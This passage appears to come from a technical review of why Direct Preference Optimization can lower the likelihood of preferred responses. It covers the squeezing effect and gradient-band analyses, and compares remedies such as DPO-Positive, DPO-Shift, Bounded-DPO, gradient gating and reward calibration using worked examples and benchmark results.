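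Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes their tokens more likely, which shrinks their gradients. If the rejected responses come from another source, their tokens may stay unlikely and their gradients large. DPO then widens the difference by making the rejected tokens even less likely. The effect partly corrects itself, because a chosen token's gradient grows again as its probability starts to fall.

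Both pushes also weaken as the margin widens. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, argues that they often don't weaken enough for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. These responses can still contribute disproportionately to the gradient.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that when an update pushes down an unlikely token, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely, and other tokens can lose probability too. They call this the squeezing effect, and it helps explain changes to tokens outside the pair that length alone does not explain.

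In the four-token example, taking one step of size 1 to lower the last token's log-probability raises every other token's score by that token's probability and lowers the last token's score by 0.95. The final column shows the result of pushing down the first token instead.

| Token | Before | Change in score | After pushing down the last | After pushing down the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
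| Second | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| Third | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| Last | 0.05 | -0.95 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

When the step pushes down the last token, that token's probability falls by only 0.037, but the first token's rises by 0.108. The other 0.071 comes from the second and third tokens, which the step did not target.

The scores of those two tokens rose, but the first token's score rose more, and probabilities depend on how scores compare. For a small step of size $\eta$ that pushes down token $l$, the log-probability of any other token $j$ changes by

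$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \eta\Big(p_j + p_l - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The sum over $k$ measures how concentrated the distribution is, and here it is 0.435. For the second token the bracket is 0.25 + 0.05 - 0.435 = -0.135, so that token loses probability. A more concentrated distribution makes the sum larger, so more tokens lose probability. A more likely target makes $p_l$ larger, which raises the bracket for the other tokens, so all three gain probability in the last column.

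Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier with fixed input features, pushing a token down always makes it less likely and always makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. The remaining tokens tend to change in ways that depend on the distribution. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this redistribution of probability in such a classifier, so the effect is not specific to language models.

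### How squeezing can reach the chosen response

DPO always pairs the downward push on the rejected response with an upward push on the chosen one. Suppose the second token in the example is the chosen one, the last is the rejected one, and both follow the same context. As in the calculation of Yuan and colleagues, the other terms of the two gradients cancel, leaving only +1 for the chosen token's score and -1 for the rejected token's. The four probabilities become 0.429, 0.486, 0.072 and 0.013. The chosen token's probability nearly doubles and the initially most likely token's probability falls, so the squeezing effect disappears.

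Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation, which Razin and colleagues had also pointed out. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren therefore looks for the effect in other contexts. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the pushes cancel fully only at the first token. After the responses diverge, each rejected token's push acts in its own context and spreads to similar contexts.

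In the example, the upward push on the second token raises its log-probability in its own context by 0.935 to first order. A downward push on an unlikely rejected token in a different but nearly equivalent context lowers that log-probability by up to 0.135, so seven pushes of that size outweigh the gain. A long rejected response could supply that many, and so could the other pairs in the dataset. The thesis attributes most of the decrease to the other pairs, because a typical dataset has thousands of them.

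But the other pairs also have chosen responses, and their upward pushes take probability away from the most likely token. If the upward and downward pushes are equally numerous and act in equally similar contexts, the squeezing terms cancel across pairs just as they do within one. The thesis's answer is the slogan "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." A prompt usually has many acceptable continuations, so upward pushes spread over many tokens, while each downward push adds probability to the same few likely ones.

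To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the preceding token, using random sequences of equal length as positive and negative examples. The predictions became flatter when the model trained on positive examples alone, and more concentrated when it trained on both kinds at equal strength. This shows that the pushes did not cancel, but it is weak evidence that squeezing was the reason. In random data, some tokens will happen to follow a given token more often in the positive sequences than in the negative ones. Repeated training would keep raising those tokens' scores and concentrate the predictions even without squeezing.

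### Which responses gained during DPO

The main evidence comes from language models. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked many responses besides the preferred and rejected ones, including paraphrases by ChatGPT, answers to other questions and random English sentences.

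During DPO, the chosen response became more likely at first and then less likely. Its likelihood fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases, as one would expect if the upward push acts mostly on the exact wording. Paraphrases of the rejected response fell faster still. Unrelated sentences also became less likely, which local interference between two similar responses would not easily explain.

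One way to find where the probability went is to record the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. Summed over each response, these log-probabilities rose on average from -113 to -63 within eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from -130 to -90. The thesis reports a similar rise in contexts taken from random responses, which suggests that the model's predictions had become more concentrated in general.

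These totals use whichever token was most likely at each measurement, so they do not track a fixed response. They show that the model became more confident in its top-ranked token, which squeezing predicts but other kinds of training can also cause. The most likely tokens also may not form a sensible answer. The thesis describes a trained model that kept repeating "thank you for using me", and attributes such loops to probability concentrating on the most likely tokens.

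Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten passes of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages, and found that likelihood fell more steeply during DPO after longer fine-tuning. This is consistent with squeezing, because fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions, but also with the simpler explanation based on gradient lengths.

### Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first

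If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore propose supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. In their experiments, the most likely tokens then lost probability when DPO began, because many of them now belonged to rejected responses. The probabilities of the other responses Ren and Sutherland tracked fell more slowly.

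They asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the resulting models' answers with those of models fine-tuned in the usual way. Before DPO, the new model won only 47% of comparisons with either judge, as expected after training on worse answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3, and after six passes, 67% and 54%. The new procedure also fine-tunes on twice as many responses, which may account for part of the gain.

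The method is risky when rejected responses are harmful, since DPO may not fully undo what the model learned in fine-tuning. As a safer alternative, the thesis suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable responses, which would spread the model's probability without training it on the rejected ones.

### Starting probabilities

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the chosen response's starting probability sets the size of its change, while gradient similarity sets the direction. They derive the same first-order change as Yuan and colleagues, but for the chosen response's probability $\pi_w$ instead of its logarithm, which multiplies the expression by $\pi_w$. This extra factor appears only because they measure the change in probability rather than log-probability. A model's starting point can still matter a great deal by changing the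 gradients.

Their corollary that DPO never narrows the difference between the two probabilities fails for the same reason. The guarantee holds only for log-probabilities. In the earlier two-parameter example, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 3. If the chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, those probabilities fall by 0.4 and 0.3 units, so the difference narrows.

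Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. While training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO, they computed $\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ for a set of probe pairs. This difference began positive and later turned negative, and the chosen log-probability rose and then fell accordingly. Yuan and colleagues' measurements had left open whether real pairs ever violate the gradient condition, but in this run they did, at least on average.

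Jian and colleagues also tested which responses gain probability. They asked the same model for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable answer. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely. Probability can therefore shift to the most likely response even when the chosen responses do not become less likely.

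Their remedy combines DPO with continued supervised fine-tuning and a penalty that applies when the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one. The penalty as printed constrains the gradients in the direction that protects the chosen response, although they argue for the opposite constraint in the text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% after fine-tuning, 35.4% after DPO and 49.3% with the new method. The continued fine-tuning could explain much of that recovery.

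### Gradients that barely overlap

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the ratio of probabilities the root cause of DPO's limitations. They give each whole response a single score and assume that the gradients of different scores are equally long and nearly at right angles. But under these assumptions, they show that DPO changes the chosen and rejected scores by equal and opposite amounts, so the imbalance does not make one score change more than the other.

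Their formula also implies that the chosen response always becomes more likely when a prompt has a single pair, so the assumptions rule out displacement in ordinary datasets with one pair per prompt. The chosen response can become less likely only if other responses to the same prompt win more comparisons, weighted by their probability.

The assumption that score gradients are equally long and at right angles also conflicts with measurements. Under it, the cosine between the chosen and rejected log-probability gradients could not exceed 0.5, but Yuan and colleagues measured 0.8 to 0.9.

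The experiments of Ma and colleagues still say something about weights. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety dataset and scored its answers for helpfulness, where higher is better, and harm, where lower is better:

| Method | Weight on the chosen response | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | equal to the rejected one's | -0.69 | -1.94 |
| Asymmetric reweighting | up to 1.3 times as large, never smaller | -0.21 | -2.55 |
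| Symmetric reweighting | larger if the chosen response is likelier, smaller if it is less likely | -0.81 | -1.82 |
| Balanced-DPO | set by the ratio of the two log-probabilities | 0.78 | -4.13 |

Balancing the probability derivatives would require a smaller weight on the chosen response whenever it is the less likely one. The symmetric method does this and did slightly worse than DPO, whereas increasing that weight and never reducing it helped. Balanced-DPO did best, but its two weights sum to 1, while DPO's sum to 2. When the log-probabilities are close, it is almost the same as DPO with half the $\beta$. If the runs used the same nominal $\beta$, this halving might explain part of the improvement.

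### Where the predictions differ

If squeezing caused most of the fall, the chosen response should suffer most when the rejected one is unlikely and the chosen one is not the model's own first choice. If similarity between the responses caused it, the worst case should be two answers from the same model. The language-model experiments of Yan and colleagues allow a comparison. They trained two Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one pass on mathematics problems. Each response came from Baichuan2-33B, from the dataset's own solutions, or from a weaker Qwen model. The average log-probability per token changed as follows:

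| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B chosen | 13B rejected | 33B chosen | 33B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | -0.050 | -0.059 | -0.003 | -0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | -0.306 | +0.158 | -0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | -0.174 | +0.002 | -0.313 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | -0.116 | +0.057 | -0.078 |

The chosen responses became less likely only when Baichuan2 had written both the chosen and rejected responses. They became more likely in the last row, where squeezing should do the most harm. The second row also contradicts the claim that the rejected response always moves faster, since the 33B model's chosen responses rose in likelihood by twice as much as its rejected ones fell. These results favour similarity as the cause of an early fall in the chosen responses' likelihood.

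These results do not rule out squeezing later in training. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the chosen response also rose at first, and the broad fall in the probability of unrelated responses developed over several passes. That fall is also evidence against the idea that lost probability disperses at random, because the random sentences would then have gained some of it. Yan and colleagues' small network could not test this idea, because every chosen and rejected response fell in probability, so the two unseen responses had to gain.

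The accounts also differ on whether the harm comes from a pair's own rejected response or from other pairs. Kim and colleagues found that a training step on a single pair raised the likelihood of its chosen response, while a joint step on many pairs lowered the likelihood of many chosen responses. This supports the thesis's emphasis on other pairs, but they measured only one step from the starting model. The difference that Jian and colleagues tracked was also positive at the start, and it turned negative later. Other pairs may therefore matter most early in training, and a pair's own gradients may become harmful later.

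The chosen response can lose probability even without squeezing. Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. With no other pairs or contexts, the squeezing terms in the output layer cancelled exactly, but the chosen token still lost probability during training. In their theory, the drop comes from movement of the hidden embedding.

Fine-tuning on rejected responses cannot show how much squeezing contributes elsewhere, because it also shrinks the rejected gradient and changes its overlap with the chosen one. Token-level measurements could help more, because squeezing should lower the likelihood of chosen tokens mainly where the model ranks another token first, and raise it where the chosen token already ranks first. Im and colleagues observed a large drop in one token per response, which would fit this pattern if those tokens rarely ranked first.

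## Penalties and reweighting that protect the preferred response

Researchers disagree about why the push on the rejected response does so much harm, but a new loss can correct this harm only by changing the two update weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. It can strengthen the push on the chosen response through $d_w$ or weaken the push on the rejected one through $d_l$. These losses keep every preference pair, whereas filtering by similarity discards some.

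### The range of weights that works

Chen and colleagues derive how large the ratio $d_w/d_l$ must be for a given pair. Let $r = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ be the length of the rejected gradient relative to the chosen one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between them, which is positive for most pairs with similar responses. The inner product of the gradients is then $\rho\,\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|$. To first order, the chosen response does not fall if

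$$d_w\|g_w\|^2 \ge d_l\,\rho\,\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\|, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} \ge \rho r$$

and the rejected response does not rise if

$$d_w\,\rho\,\|g_w\|\,\|g_l\| \le d_l\|g_l\|^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{d_w}{d_l} \le \frac{r}{\rho}$$

The disentanglement band runs from $\rho r$ to $r/\rho$. For the example gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), $r$ is 2.236 and $\rho$ is 0.894, so the band runs from 2 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so the likelihoods of both responses fall.

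The upper limit is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one, so the band narrows as the gradients align. The upper limit is more than six times the lower one at a cosine of 0.4, 1.56 times at 0.8, and only 1.23 times at 0.9. Yuan and colleagues measured cosines between 0.8 and 0.9, so the band can be narrow in practice. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights work.

The band also differs from pair to pair. If two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, the ratio must lie between 0.9 and 1.11, which DPO already satisfies. A ratio of 2 would stop the fall in the first example but would make the rejected response more likely here, and no constant ratio suits both pairs.

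### Penalties and targets for the chosen response

DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty that applies only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Let $\delta_w = s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $\delta_l = s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}}$ be the changes in the two log-probabilities since training began. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\delta_w - \delta_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-\delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

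When $\delta_w$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO with a ratio of 1. When $\delta_w$ is negative, each unit of decline counts $1+\lambda$ times, so the ratio rises to $1+\lambda$. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used $\lambda = 5$, which gives a ratio of 6. In the first worked example, the DPO loss improved from 0.693 to 0.241, but with this penalty it would worsen to 3.72.

For the example gradients, ratios of 1 and 6 both lie outside the band. At a ratio of 1, the chosen response falls by 1 and the rejected one by 3. At a ratio of 6, they rise by 4 and 7. If the gradients stay fixed, training takes about four steps down for every step up. After five steps, the chosen response is back where it started and the rejected one has fallen by 5. The average ratio over those steps is 2, the lower limit of the band. DPO-Positive can therefore reach the lower limit on average without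 measuring any gradients, provided that $1+\lambda$ exceeds it. But it holds the chosen response near its reference value and does little to raise it.

Cho and colleagues saw this in a small network that chose among four responses to each of four prompts. DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling, but for one prompt the chosen response's probability stayed almost the same as in the reference model. Some responses absent from the data became more likely, as they did under DPO.

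A log-likelihood term is simpler. It adds $-\alpha s_w$ to the DPO loss, which amounts to continued supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The rejected weight stays the same, and the chosen weight grows by $\alpha$:

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)}$$

With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the ratio starts at 21. To start inside the example's band, $\alpha$ would have to be between 0.05 and 0.075. Even then the ratio would rise out of the band, because the sigmoid shrinks as the margin widens while $\alpha$ stays constant. Once the sigmoid has dropped to 0.21, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives a ratio of 3.3. Cho and colleagues argue more generally that a term strong enough to correct DPO comes to dominate the update.

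A high ratio may raise the rejected response's probability only briefly. As the model becomes certain of the chosen response, the chosen gradient shrinks, $r$ grows, and both limits of the band move up. Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. With $\alpha = 1$, the chosen responses approached a probability of 1 and the rejected ones approached 0. The model had nearly memorized the data, and when asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, it produced a long string of fractions.

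Cal-DPO gives each log-probability a target. With $\kappa = 1/(2\beta)$, its loss, in the form that appears in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\delta_w - \delta_l]\big) + (\delta_w - \kappa)^2 + (\delta_l + \kappa)^2$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, the squared terms pull the chosen log-probability toward 5 above its reference value and the rejected one toward 5 below. Differentiating gives the weights:

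$$d_w = \beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) + 2(\kappa - \delta_w), \qquad d_l = \beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) + 2(\kappa + \delta_l)$$

At the start both weights equal 10.05, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step and can lower the chosen response just as easily. Later steps correct for this. Once the chosen response has dropped by 1 and the rejected one by 3, their weights are 12.05 and 4.05, so the chosen response has about three times the weight of the rejected one. If the rejected response drops well below its target, $d_l$ becomes negative and the update pushes it back up.

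The two targets are 10 apart, so Cal-DPO trains toward a smaller margin than DPO can reach. Its weights are 200 times DPO's at the start and grow with distance from the targets, while DPO-Positive's weight on the chosen response changes abruptly at the reference value. Either property could make training harder to control, and the DPO-PG paper reports instability with both methods.

### Scaling down the rejected response

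Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\delta_w - f\,\delta_l]\big)$$

The ratio is $1/f$ for every pair. Compared with a DPO step of the same overall scale, the weaker push on the rejected response adds $(1-f)\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ to the change in the chosen log-probability and $(1-f)\|g_l\|^2$ to the change in the rejected one. With the example gradients, $f = 0.5$ stops the chosen log-probability from falling, but the rejected one falls by only 0.5 per step instead of 3, so the margin grows by 0.5 instead of 2.

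Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the inner product is positive but smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$. They measured both quantities for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. For most of the others, DPO would already make the chosen response more likely, and weakening the downward push on the rejected response would reduce that gain. The inner product was below $\|g_l\|^2$ for 81.7% of the pairs. For nearly all the rest, a DPO step on the pair alone would make both responses more likely. Their averages also imply that the margin loses at least four units of log-probability for each unit that the chosen response regains.

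With any $f$ below 1, DPO-Shift also penalizes a joint fall in the two log-probabilities, an effect that a single step does not show. If both fall by the same amount $k$, the bracket in the DPO loss stays the same, but the bracket in DPO-Shift shrinks by $(1-f)k$, which becomes substantial when $k$ is large. This may be why even $f = 0.99$ visibly raised the chosen log-probabilities in Yang and colleagues' experiments while leaving the margins almost unchanged. An $f$ above 1 rewards a joint fall without limit. When they tried 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

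Their main experiments trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback for one pass, with ten fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.95 and six schedules that moved $f$ toward or away from 1. Smaller factors left the chosen responses more likely and made the model rank fewer test pairs correctly. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored out of 10:

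| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Three of the ten fixed values beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen, and strong reductions clearly made results worse. With sixteen settings to choose from, the best one would probably beat DPO slightly even if the method made no difference.

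With $f = 0.95$, DPO-Shift gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood than DPO did, but neither of the two models trained with it scored higher on MT-Bench than its DPO counterpart. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on the chosen test responses. It was 4.5 with DPO-Shift and 19.0 with DPO, a difference in log-probability of 1.45 per token, or nearly 290 for a 200-token response. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge did prefer DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1, but its instructions included closeness to a reference answer from the dataset as a criterion, which favours a model that stays near the chosen responses.

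### Bounding the rejected response's influence

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, lets the push on the rejected response fade as that response becomes less likely. It replaces the rejected response's current probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture never drops below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes, so lowering that response can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. In the first worked example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss would rise from 0.693 to 1.26, because the rejected response's fall of 23 counts as only 0.69 while the chosen response's fall of 10 counts in full.

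Cho and colleagues argue for the bound partly from the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected probability, which grows without limit under DPO. As with the similar arguments of Feng and colleagues and Yan and colleagues, that growth cancels in the parameter update. The change in the weights is real, however. With $x_2$ again standing for the rejected response's probability relative to the reference model's, the ratio is

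$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda x_2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio starts at 2, reaches 3 when the rejected response is half as likely as it was originally, and is about 149 when that response's log-probability has fallen by 5. For the example gradients, the ratio starts at the lower limit of the band and rises to the upper limit of 2.5, where the rejected response has lost a third of its original probability. Any further fall would push the ratio past the limit and make the rejected response more likely again. So if the gradients stay fixed, the rejected response stays near that probability while the chosen one keeps getting more likely. DPO-Positive, by contrast, holds the chosen response's probability steady and keeps lowering the rejected one's.

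Cho and colleagues also prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability if the dataset has a single pair and the loss never increases. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its log-probability can then fall by at most 0.69. The guarantee does not extend to a dataset with many pairs, because the average loss can improve while the loss on one pair gets worse.

In the 100-pass run on Qwen, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, while Bounded-DPO, DPO-Positive and the log-likelihood term all raised the chosen response's and lowered the rejected response's. Cho and colleagues also reported the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It was 372 for DPO, 347 with the log-likelihood term, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for Bounded-DPO.

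For the main comparison, they trained the models on the full datasets and tested them on GSM8K and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

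Bounded-DPO scored highest in all three columns, but by small margins. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the sampling error of a score near 70 is about 2 points, more than the 7B model's gain over DPO. Each configuration ran once, and the final scores come from each method's best combination of learning rate and number of passes. The other two remedies beat DPO in some columns and lost to it in others, even though both had kept the chosen response's likelihood from falling in the 100-pass run.

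### Gating by the rejected response's probability

Gradient-Gated DPO multiplies the rejected term by a factor $g$, as DPO-Shift does, but computes a separate factor for each pair at each step:

$$g = \sigma\big(a\,[\,p - \tau\,]\big)$$

Here $p$ summarizes the probabilities the model assigns to the rejected response's tokens, $\tau$ is a threshold and $a$ sets how sharply the gate $g$ closes near $\tau$. The gate is meant to weaken the push against the rejected response only when that response is already so unlikely that pushing it down further would mainly lower the probability of other responses. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so it cannot lower the loss by changing the gate.

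One version takes $p$ to be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $a = 50$. The gate $g$ is close to 1 at a mean of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.1, and 0.08 at 0.05. The ratio $d_w/d_l = 1/g$ can range from about 1 to 149. The other version uses the token probability at the tenth percentile, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to close the gate. It sets $\tau = 0.005$, so $g$ cannot drop below 0.44 and the ratio cannot exceed 2.3.

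Gating also makes training push the chosen response up for longer. The gate gives less weight to the fall in the rejected response's likelihood, so the sigmoid factor that scales the push on both responses shrinks more slowly than under DPO. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the factor fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% with either gate.

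The main experiment trained this model on about 5,000 pairs for five passes and compared log-probabilities with those of the starting model:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | -11.90 | -26.35 | +14.45 | -27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | -10.60 | -25.40 | +14.81 | -25.07 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | -6.74 | +7.77 | -3.02 |
| Gated, geometric mean | +1.17 | -7.31 | +8.48 | -1.42 |
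| Gated, tenth percentile | +1.30 | -7.60 | +8.90 | -3.86 |

Gating turned the chosen response's fall of nearly 12 under DPO into a small rise and almost eliminated the fall in unrelated responses, but it also reduced the margin by about 40%. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, and its results are too close to those of the gated runs to rank them. These figures can shift by several units between experiments. In a later sweep over thresholds, with the same model and the same nominal amount of training, the chosen response changed by -4.84 under DPO and by +3.50 and +3.93 with the default gates.

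It is also unclear whether the gate helps by acting on the right pairs or simply by weakening the push overall. The gate averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training in both versions, so the natural control would be a constant factor of that size. The DPO-Shift run is not a suitable control because its results are so close to DPO's that its factor was probably near 1.

Gating made the chosen response more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. On LLaMA-7B with Anthropic-HH, DPO had lowered the chosen response's likelihood by only 0.06, so there was little to correct. In that setting, the tenth-percentile gate raised the rejected response's likelihood by 0.08, and by 2.17 after extra supervised fine-tuning. *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes this to the positive inner product, because raising the chosen response also raises the rejected one once the push on the rejected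 response is weak enough. In these cases, the ratio has passed the band's upper limit.

A pilot with 30 prompts tested answer quality. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 picked whichever of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Across 32 comparisons with their ungated counterparts, the gated models had win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. All the comparisons used the same prompts, and both kinds of model often repeated themselves. When asked to describe the sea, the DPO model repeated "flat" more than 50 times and still won, because the gated model had described how to make a picture of the sea.

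### Matching the weights to the gradients

The table below gives the ratio for each loss at the start of training and after the chosen response has dropped by 1 and the rejected one by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | $d_w/d_l$ at the start | After the drop |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 1 | 6 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 21 | 23 |
| Cal-DPO | 1 | 3.0 |
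| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2 | 21 |

All these ratios depend on log-probabilities and fixed settings, while the band depends on the gradients. A loss may adjust the ratio after the chosen response's log-probability has changed, but it lacks the gradient information needed to set the right ratio for a pair in advance.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed a normalized update that uses the gradients directly. It divides each gradient by its own length before subtracting one from the other. The weights are then $1/\|g_w\|$ and $1/\|g_l\|$, and their ratio is $r$. Because the cosine is below 1 for any two gradients that point in different directions, $r$ always lies between $\rho r$ and $r/\rho$. Substituting these weights into the first-order estimates gives, in units of the learning rate,

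$$\Delta s_w \approx \|g_w\|(1-\rho), \qquad \Delta s_l \approx -\|g_l\|(1-\rho)$$

so the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls. Both changes are small when the gradients are closely aligned. At a cosine of 0.9, the chosen response gains only a tenth of what it would gain from the normalized chosen gradient alone.

Chen and colleagues show that $r$ is also the safest choice in the band. Because it is the geometric mean of the two limits, the actual ratio can be off by a factor of up to $1/\rho$ in either direction before the likelihood of one of the responses moves the wrong way. This tolerance is 25% at a cosine of 0.8 and 11% at 0.9.

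### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues turn this result into reward calibration, a procedure that steers an existing loss toward the centre of the band. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the two log-probabilities and, from the formula for the loss, the current weights $d_w$ and $d_l$.
2. Estimate the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the target ratio $r$.
3. Compute the correction $m = \sqrt{r \div (d_w/d_l)}$.
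4. Multiply the chosen gradient by $m$, divide the rejected gradient by $m$, and take the step.

The new ratio is $m^2$ times the old one, so it equals $r$ exactly. The correction applies only when the software computes gradients, so the loss value stays the same. For the example pair under DPO, $m$ is about 1.5, and the weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.50 and 0.67. The chosen response then gains 0.16 instead of losing 1, and the rejected one loses 0.35 instead of 3. The margin still grows, but at about a quarter of DPO's rate.

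Measuring gradient lengths over all the parameters would add a full backward pass for each response, so Chen and colleagues measure them over only the output layer, or the last adapter layers when they train with LoRA. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band was similar in width to the one computed from all the parameters and followed the same trend. Single pairs give noisy estimates, so the procedure keeps running averages of the logarithms of the lengths and weights. It also limits the correction according to the current cosine. The weight the averages give to recent steps made little difference on Pythia-2.8B, where the average benchmark score stayed between 28.4 and 29.0 over a wide range of settings.

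The procedure aims for an average value of $r$ rather than the current pair's value, and it centres the limit on the correction on the same average. With a tolerance of 11% to 25%, a pair whose gradients have unusual lengths can therefore still end up outside its own band. The band also doesn't account for the effects of other pairs in the batch or of the optimizer. With CPO on Mistral-7B, calibration kept the ratio mostly inside the band, but both log-probabilities still fell together for short periods.

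Chen and colleagues tested the method mainly on UltraFeedback, training four models for one pass over the data. Without calibration, DPO and IPO on the two Pythia models often had ratios below the lower limit, and both responses became less likely. With calibration, the ratio stayed closer to the centre, and the likelihood of the chosen response more often held steady or rose while that of the rejected response fell. Calibration increased training time by around 3% on Mistral-7B and 18% on Pythia-410M, where they trained all the parameters.

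The effect on benchmark scores varied much more. The table gives average scores without and with calibration, over four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the other models:

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
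| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The 12-point gain from adding calibration to DPO on Mistral-7B mostly reflects how poorly DPO did without it. The model trained without calibration scored close to random guessing on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and MMLU-Pro. DPO with calibration averaged only 0.3 points more than a baseline that appears to be the starting model, which scored 36.13. After two passes through the data, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it.

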